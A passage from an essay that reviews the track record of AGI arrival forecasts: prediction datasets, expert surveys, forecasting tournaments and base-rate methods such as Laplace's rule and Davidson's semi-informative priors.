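Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of known work will take, even for something as creative as a video game. But mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Many predictors in the collection reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain, which treats the whole problem as grind. Armstrong and Sotala objected that these predictors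 often did not argue that new insights were unnecessary. Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that models generally beat expert judgment and that all kinds of prediction should express more uncertainty.

### The column that did not mean "expert"

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to depend on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data have no column for whether the predictor was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the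 supposed number of experts. Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each had at least one prediction in the "expert" group and one in the other, depending on whether they had given an argument for it. Bostrom counted as an expert, as did Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, but the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

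Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. The table combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection. The medians use only predictions made since 2000.

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
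| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ after all, although the last column's figures for futurists and "others" are based on only six people each. People who work on AGI expect it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was near. The data don't show which explanation is correct, or whether any group's forecast is right.

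AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained. The median stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's method of assigning years. The edited dataset still overrepresents people with something exciting to announce, because it consists mostly of voluntary public statements. When AI Impacts compared these statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade.

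### Twenty years away, or just before death

The tendency to put AI about twenty years away remained after the regrouping, except among the "others". One cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important and far enough that nobody will check it during the predictor's career. But the way Armstrong assigned years may have produced part of the cluster. If he read "within forty years" as a range, its midpoint was twenty years away. AI Impacts notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could likewise be recorded as dates fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

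To avoid this, AI Impacts recorded the year by which each person had implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, which gave a median of 2037. This method can err in the opposite direction, by recording dates that are too late. Somebody who says that AI will certainly exist by 2100 may expect it much sooner, but the dataset records 2100.

Another suspicion is that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these, or 22%, put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is hardly more than the 18% or so expected by chance if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over thirty years in either direction.

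AI Impacts tested the same idea using predictors' ages. If people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old should predict a wait several decades longer than a 70-year-old does. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

### Platt's Law

Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. Yudkowsky used it to tease Open Philanthropy. Vinge's 1993 essay reports a looser version, in which Platt remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for the previous thirty years. That remark is as much about how long people had been predicting AI as about how far ahead they put it.

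Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, plotted the rule that forecasts put AGI thirty years away as a line on a chart of AI Impacts' data, and thought it held up well for a joke. Karnofsky doubted that a line fitted to the points would match it, and when Barnett ran an ordinary regression, it didn't. For a forecast made in 2020, the fitted line put AGI more than thirty years away.

Such a regression is very sensitive to a few extreme values. If nine people predict AI in 25 years and a tenth predicts it in 300, the mean wait is 52.5 years but the median is 25. When Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the line came much closer to Platt's. The median wait in his data was 25 years.

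*Biological Anchors* splits the law into two weaker claims. The first is that the average predicted date gets about a year later every year, which looks roughly true from 1960 to the present but less clearly so after 1980. The second is that predictions average about thirty years ahead, which is close to true with the distant dates removed. But any collection of predictions has some average, and it is not obvious that Cotra's 32 years is suspiciously close to 25.

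A forecaster can be consistent even if their predicted date keeps receding. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far. The chance that it has not arrived after 30 years is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is 30 years away. After ten years without AGI, the median is still 30 years away, because the forecaster has learned nothing from those ten years. So far as Platt's Law holds, it is therefore better evidence that forecasts carry little information about the date than that they are biased toward a wrong one.

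Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how much the law mattered to him. One thought it suggested that bias had guided Cotra's choice of inputs, and another replied that all his main arguments would stand without it. People who used Cotra's model did not all get 30 years. Karnofsky's median was 40 years away, and some others' were 15 or less.

Recent forecasts do not fit the rule. In *clarifying how our ai timelines forecasts have changed since*, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* lists his successive medians for AGI. His median was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. The wait went from about seven years to six and then to ten in less than a year. The dates respond to evidence, since he revised them as he changed his model and saw new results, but a median that can move four years in seven months is not yet precise.

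### What anyone can score before AGI arrives

Until AGI arrives, a prediction of its date can only be proven wrong. The predictions that have failed so far are also unrepresentative, because those with shorter timelines reach their dates sooner. Suppose that in each of four years, three people predicted AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By 2012, the results would look like this:

| Made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
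|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Open |
| 2000 | Failed | Open | Open |
| 2010 | Open | Open | Open |

Three of the four 10-year predictions have failed, compared with only one of the four 30-year predictions. This is because the longer predictions have had less chance to be proven wrong, not because the people who made them were more skilled.

Armstrong and Sotala overlooked this when they compared 15 failed predictions with the whole collection. Because the two distributions looked alike, they inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If people had always predicted in the same way, the failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest, as in the table. A match suggests that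 recent predictors give fewer distant dates than earlier ones did.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. For any given number of years, the share of people who expected AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Only the six predictions made before 1980 stand out, because all of them were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability that all six would be is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

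Not all researchers were optimists then. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and their median estimate for human-level AI was fifty years away, or the early 2020s. The survey seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median may have been lower. But it covered ten times as many people as the pre-1980 predictions, which suggests that those who published early dates were not typical.

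The accuracy of any past AGI forecast depends on when AGI arrives. The next table shows four predictions someone might have made in 1990.

| Prediction made in 1990 | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 years early | 80 years early |
| 2020, "a few decades" | 10 years early | 60 years early |
| 2050 | 20 years late | 30 years early |
| 2140 | 110 years late | 60 years late |

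The first two predictions have failed and the last two are still open. If AGI arrives in 2030, though, the 2020 forecast will have been the closest of the four, off by 10 years, or a quarter of the actual 40-year wait. If AGI arrives in 2080, the 2020 forecast will have been as far off as the one for 2140.

Karnofsky used this reasoning to defend Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he took to be about 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky's own median was 2060, and by that standard he thought Moravec's guess was impressively good, especially compared with most people's assumption that AI was nowhere near. This is a fair reply to someone who already expects AGI within a few decades. It cannot persuade anyone else, because it judges the old forecast by a present one, so the old forecast's apparent accuracy can't count as evidence for the present one.

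The same problem affects criticism of forecasts as too late. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's conclusion as "twenty years too late", but the twenty years is only the difference between two forecasts.

### Forecasts of other technologies

Forecasts of technologies that already exist don't have this problem, because they can be wrong in either direction. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mentions powered flight and nuclear weapons, which people foresaw but could not date. Some predictions were decades too early and others were decades too late. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

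Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Judges decided that fewer than half had appeared by the end of the century. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, which Albright attributed to the long, steady fall in the cost of components. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and overconfident about nearly everything else.

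Carie Mullins (2012) of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, scored nearly a thousand forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*. In a related paper, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Shannon Fye, Mullins and two colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to its accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

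Cotra's model is quantitative and concerns computers, which should count in its favor, but it looks thirty years ahead, where the record is weakest.

Scott Alexander's parody in *Biological Anchors* shows how a forecast can fail when it extrapolates the wrong quantity. A Victorian scientist assumes that a ship can travel to the Moon once it is about as large as the Moon. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was 200 meters long, and the scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 meters across, a tenth of its real size. Ships therefore have to grow 1,750-fold, which takes 10.8 doublings at 18 years each, and people reach the Moon in 2052. The trend in ship length was real but had nothing to do with rockets. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get that year.

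### Two verdicts on the futurists

Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, assessed individual forecasters in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). He gave Kurzweil a score of 7% and found most of the other famous futurists about as inaccurate. Some less famous people did far better, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won every public bet of his that had come due. Luu thought the poor forecasters tended to extend exponential trends or tell a broad story about the future without knowing much about the technologies involved.

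Karnofsky reached a milder conclusion the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had commissioned the forecasting consultancy Arb Research to collect and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time, and Heinlein much less often. Karnofsky considered Asimov's record impressive and Clarke's solid, given how far ahead they had predicted.

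Luu and Arb Research disagree partly because they scored different people. Luu mostly scored professional futurists, while Arb Research scored writers whom Karnofsky chose because they had made many predictions. Luu also graded more strictly. A generous grader would count a prediction such as "computers will transform education" as true, while a strict one would call it too vague to score. Differences in grading can change the results a lot. Kurzweil judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 correct, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of them true.

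Luu and Karnofsky also set different standards. Luu asked whether the methods were reliable enough to trust, while Karnofsky asked whether the record was so bad that nobody should attempt long forecasts. A hit rate of 45% could support either view, because its meaning depends on how hard the predictions were. Someone who makes 100 predictions that everyone else considers 5% likely, and gets 30 right, has shown more foresight than someone who gets 90 right by predicting the obvious. Caplan's perfect score needs the same caution, since a bettor can choose only the questions on which an opponent seems badly wrong.

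Luu argued that Cotra's model also resembled the futurists' work, because it depended on a forecast of hardware prices by someone who was not an expert in semiconductors. He thought its output was absurd too, because a sixfold change in that forecast seemed to raise the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 34% to 52%. A defender of the report showed that he had misread the comparison, and Luu corrected the passage. The 34% assumed no improvement in hardware, and the 52% assumed an improvement of 144 × 6, or almost a thousandfold. A further ten-thousandfold improvement raised the figure to 78%. Each factor of ten therefore adds about six percentage points, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some twenty orders of magnitude. Luu's point about expertise remains, but even an error of several orders of magnitude in the final price of computation would change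 the model's answer for 2100 less than he had thought.

### More than ten years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviewed studies that might show whether anyone can make useful forecasts ten or more years ahead, but he learned very little from them. Most old forecasts are too vague for readers to agree on whether they came true. Few include probabilities, so nobody can check whether events that a forecaster called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. It is also hard to judge decades later how difficult a question looked at the time, and without knowing this there is no fair baseline for comparison.

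He concluded that almost nobody had kept the records needed to find out whether long-range forecasting is possible. To score thirty-year forecasts in 2019, he would have needed people to write down precise questions and probabilities by 1989. Cotra published probabilities for particular years, so later researchers will be able to score her forecasts, though on only one event.

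## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Some researchers have begun keeping the records that Muehlhauser could not find. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using nearly the same questions each time. Other projects ask forecasters to predict AI results a few years ahead, and many of those results are now known.

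### Four surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace and colleagues asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the 2023 version, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, even if nobody adopted them, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. This standard is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI because machines must do every task both better and more cheaply than people.

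Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A separate group of respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
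| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The December 2024 figures, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of the 2,052 people who replied, AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake.

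Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave it as 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060. Over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to respondents' opinions.

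The same respondents changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. What respondents had learned about those tasks does not explain why they moved the more distant date 13 years earlier, though a researcher could reasonably move that date more than the near ones, for example after deciding that a single method might work for everything.

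A few of the early forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be writing high-school essays by 2026, and students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT by the end of 2022. They also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but because they had thought that the likely outcome, it is very little evidence about their judgment.

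### Who replied

A falling response rate would bias the dates if people who expect AI soon were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says she tries to prevent this by writing to each author individually, paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 she also compared people who replied with those who did not. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date slightly earlier.

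Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. They might know more about what is coming, or they might be more inclined to believe their employers' predictions. The latest results were 21 months old when they appeared, and none of the respondents had seen GPT-5 when they answered.

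### Every task or every occupation

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet respondents have always expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades later than every task. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

In 2016, respondents thought AI would outperform people at every task in 45 years, which ought to include the tasks of AI research. Oddly, when Grace and colleagues asked about the occupation of AI researcher, the median answers were 80 years for people who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America.

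Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Before answering the question about every occupation, respondents considered four specific jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons and shop assistants may have made full automation seem further away. The question about every occupation also lacked the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Some respondents may not have considered physical work until they were asked about occupations, or may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

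Press reports usually give only the earlier date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 data, pooled the answers to both questions and changed how individual forecasts are combined. This moved the median from 2047 to 2073.

The survey's headline date depends on how the forecasts are combined, and it is not a typical respondent's answer. Grace fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Suppose three people give AI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of arriving by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think AI is more likely to arrive later. The reanalysis used the median, which in this example is 40% and would give a later date. Both methods are valid, but the first gives the group's average probability and the second gives the middle respondent's. A reader who sees only "researchers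 expect AI by 2047" cannot tell which was used.

### Years or probabilities

Grace's surveys use two versions of the question about when AI will arrive. Half of the respondents get three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and name the year by which AI is that likely to have arrived. The others get three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that AI will arrive within each. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both versions, because each covers three points on the same curve of probability over time.

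In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of high-level machine intelligence put a 50% chance 17 years away. The figure was 34 years among those who were asked how likely it was within a given number of years. For example, the same person might answer 20 years when asked for the 50% date, but give only a 30% chance when asked about the next 20 years. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace weights them equally.

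Respondents in 2023 forecast a wait of 34 years or half that, depending on which version of the questionnaire they happened to get. That difference is larger than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. The trend is more trustworthy than any single date because each survey used both versions in the same way. Even the later 2023 forecast was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Researchers did come to expect AI sooner, but the surveys cannot establish whether they expect it in the 2040s or the 2070s.

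### Other surveys, other definitions

Earlier surveys asked about an easier target. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date they gave for a 50% chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050. The easier and harder definitions share a name, and people confuse them. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses Müller and Bostrom's definition when it reports the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, which used the harder one.

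In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers, using another altered definition, and got a date of 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. This group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076 despite three years of steady progress, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such a system already existed, and another 44% expected one within five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but the difference from 2042 is far too large to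 be noise. Much of it must come from the easier definition and nearly two years of further progress.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wanted forecasts he could check soon. In 2021 he paid the prediction company Hypermind to run a contest with cash prizes, in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could judge both their accuracy and their confidence.

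Two of the benchmarks, which Steinhardt had helped create, tested general ability. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time solved about 7% of them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. A third benchmark tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos, and a fourth tested whether it could classify images that an attacker had subtly altered to fool it.

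| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Progress was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Much faster |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Faster |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slower |

The forecasters had expected AI to reach 52% on MATH in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised at first by how high that was, and said his own range might not have gone up to 50%. Google's language model Minerva reached that level three years early. If Google had published the result a few days later, it would have missed the June deadline and the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the 2023 forecast would still have been far too low.

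The forecasters overestimated progress on altered images, a problem that attracted less money than language models and had resisted years of research. They were therefore not simply pessimistic about AI, even though they underestimated language models, which were improving quickly because companies were investing heavily in them.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and finally read and challenged other teams' arguments. The institute paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on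 distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast.

Most of the questions were about disasters, but some were about AI. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due, including four on AI: the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, a test of reading comprehension, and the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress on all four was faster than most participants had expected. On average, superforecasters had given results this good a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

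The olympiad forecast was the furthest off. The median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the subjects that the institute could score. Both groups were too optimistic about technologies for fighting climate change, such as cheap hydrogen. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not correlated with any particular view of the long-term risks. This matters for AGI because the obvious way to use a tournament is to adopt the long-term views of the best short-term forecasters, and in this tournament those forecasters did not share a view.

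The tournament's superforecasters also forecast spending, prices and algorithms, which are inputs to Cotra's model. The institute found that using their forecasts in place of Cotra's moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million, but by early 2025 GPT-4.5 had already cost about four times that. Superforecasters are good at estimating how often familiar kinds of events happen, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that companies would start spending far more than before.

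### A panel that forecasts every month

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers for new forecasts every month, alongside a group of superforecasters. Frequent questions with near deadlines give the panelists feedback that the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's dataset never had.

Early results show experts underestimating progress again. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems. When it appeared in 2025, no leading model could solve any of its "Hard" problems. The median expert on the panel forecast a best score of 14%, and AI has reached 33%. The benchmark's creators regularly add problems, so the forecast and the result may refer to sets of different difficulty, and the true error could be smaller or larger than 19 percentage points. The institute still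 concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The panel's experts generally expect more progress than the public does, but far less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. According to Portfolio, members of the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the panel's questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

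The panel has also had trouble with wording. One question describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the chance of each scenario, including 28% for the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that answers to such a question depend heavily on how the scenarios are described. Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress, so respondents who expected almost none had to choose it too.

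Another problem was that the question asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 28% for the slow scenario if they expected 28% of the panel to choose it. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the mistakes.

### Later dates and better benchmarks

In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert still put AGI at 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are based on the institute's demanding definition and are conditional on AGI arriving this century.

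Even if these forecasters keep underestimating benchmark scores, their record does not establish that AGI will come well before 2050, though it may. A forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI will solve hard programming problems can still be right that such problems are a small part of what professionals do. Forecasters might also respond to a surprising score by deciding that the benchmark was easier than they had thought.

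Between a snapshot from 2025 and late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI moved from September 2027 to August 2028, and the median for a "general" one moved from November 2030 to October 2032. AI systems kept breaking benchmark records during the same period. The forecasts may have moved later partly because different people were forecasting, since anyone can join or leave.

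The questions' conditions may explain more of it. To count as general on Metaculus, a system must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions and convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation that can include images and sound. Progress in mathematics or programming helps little with assembling the car. A forecaster might also doubt that anyone will run the required tests on time, and so predict a later date for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities.

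### How much a surprise should move the date

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and then AI does much better than expected on a benchmark. The effect on the forecast depends on how much more likely such a result would be if AGI is coming by 2035 than if it is not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of the result if it is not).

The old odds that AGI is near are 1 to 4, or 20%. If the result is twice as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, the odds become 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 23%. Contests measure how surprising the result was, but none has measured this ratio, which the calculation requires. People who think benchmarks test the abilities AGI requires will choose a high ratio, and people who think AI is just learning to pass tests will choose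 one close to 1.

Surprises that share a cause are also weaker evidence than they seem. MATH, MMLU and the olympiad medal all depended on rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who made the single mistake of underestimating that improvement would have got all three wrong. In the example, three independent results that each doubled the odds would raise the probability from 20% to 67%, but if the second and third added nothing to the first, it would rise only to 33%.

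Forecasters can still learn from repeated errors in one direction. Someone who has underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for four years should raise their forecast for next year, and others can check the new forecast within months. Grace and colleagues describe the long-range dates as educated guesses from people who know the technology but have no unusual skill at forecasting. No forecaster has yet had the chance to show skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, and those who predicted benchmark scores most accurately have shown only that they understand one factor that affects the date.

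## What base rates can say about a first-ever event

People who argue about AGI's date use "base rate" to mean either how often AGI forecasts have failed or how often events like AGI happen in a given year. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed has failed, but this does not make the chance of AGI next year close to zero.

Every prediction that a powered airplane would fly by 1902 failed, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Until an event happens for the first time, the record of past predictions contains only failures, whether the event is one year away or a thousand. The number of failures also depends on how many people made predictions. If fifty people had predicted AGI for 2000, they would have added fifty failures to the record, even though only one more year had passed without AGI.

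A poor record is still a reason to give less weight to the next forecast of the same kind. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky writes that earlier failures justify "defeasible skepticism" about a new argument. A good enough argument can overcome this skepticism. But a reader who rejects a forecast still needs some probability for AGI, and the failed forecasts don't provide one. The number of years researchers have worked on AI without building AGI is a better place to start.

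### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. He assumed that the chance is the same every day, and that before the first day all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely. The probability is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

The same reasoning works for repeated failure. Let p be the unknown chance of success in each year. After n failures, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of failing n times in a row, and the average value of p is

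∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted the years without AGI from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64, and the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

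Davidson then explained why that figure is unreliable. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too high for any ambitious project. The result also depends on the unit of time. The ten-year chance falls to 83% if the forecaster counts in two-year periods and rises to 99% if they count in months.

Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/a, instead of Laplace's 1/2. After n failures, the yearly chance is then

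1/(a + n).

To get the chance for the next k years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

P(AGI within k years) = k/(a + n + k − 1).

The table applies this to the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI.

| First-year chance | Chance in 2027 | Chance within ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 2195 |
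| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 3095 |

Seventy years without AGI reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 50% to 1.4%, but they reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 (0.33%) only to 0.27%. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries therefore learns little from those years. As Davidson points out, people who think AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must also think that it looked extremely hard in 1956, because the failures so far cannot justify their view on their own.

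The choice of units stops mattering if the forecaster derives the starting chance from a longer period. Suppose AGI seemed to have a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. That implies a first-year chance of 1 in 181, or a first-month chance of 1 in 2,161. Either way, the chance for the next ten years comes to 3.8%.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, called the method useless because AGI research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson's answer to such objections is that the trials need not be real. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and a 50% chance within 299 years. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to identify a first trial, but still has to defend the 25%.

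The formula also implies that AGI was more likely in the first year of research than in any later one. To correct this, Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so its chance starts very low, rises and then slowly falls. With the chance for the first century kept at 25%, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements raised the chance because it moved probability from the early decades, which have already passed, into later ones. This assumes that nobody knows how many of the achievements remain. A forecaster who thought that most of them remain would get a lower figure.

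### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Davidson estimated the first-year chance from four reference classes. The last column below applies his rates to the ten years after 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field | 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are now trying to build | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
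| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4.0% |

For the first class, he listed 11 scientific and technological efforts that had succeeded, after a median of 75 years. The list leaves out efforts that failed, so for his lower figure he assumed only a 25% chance of success within a century.

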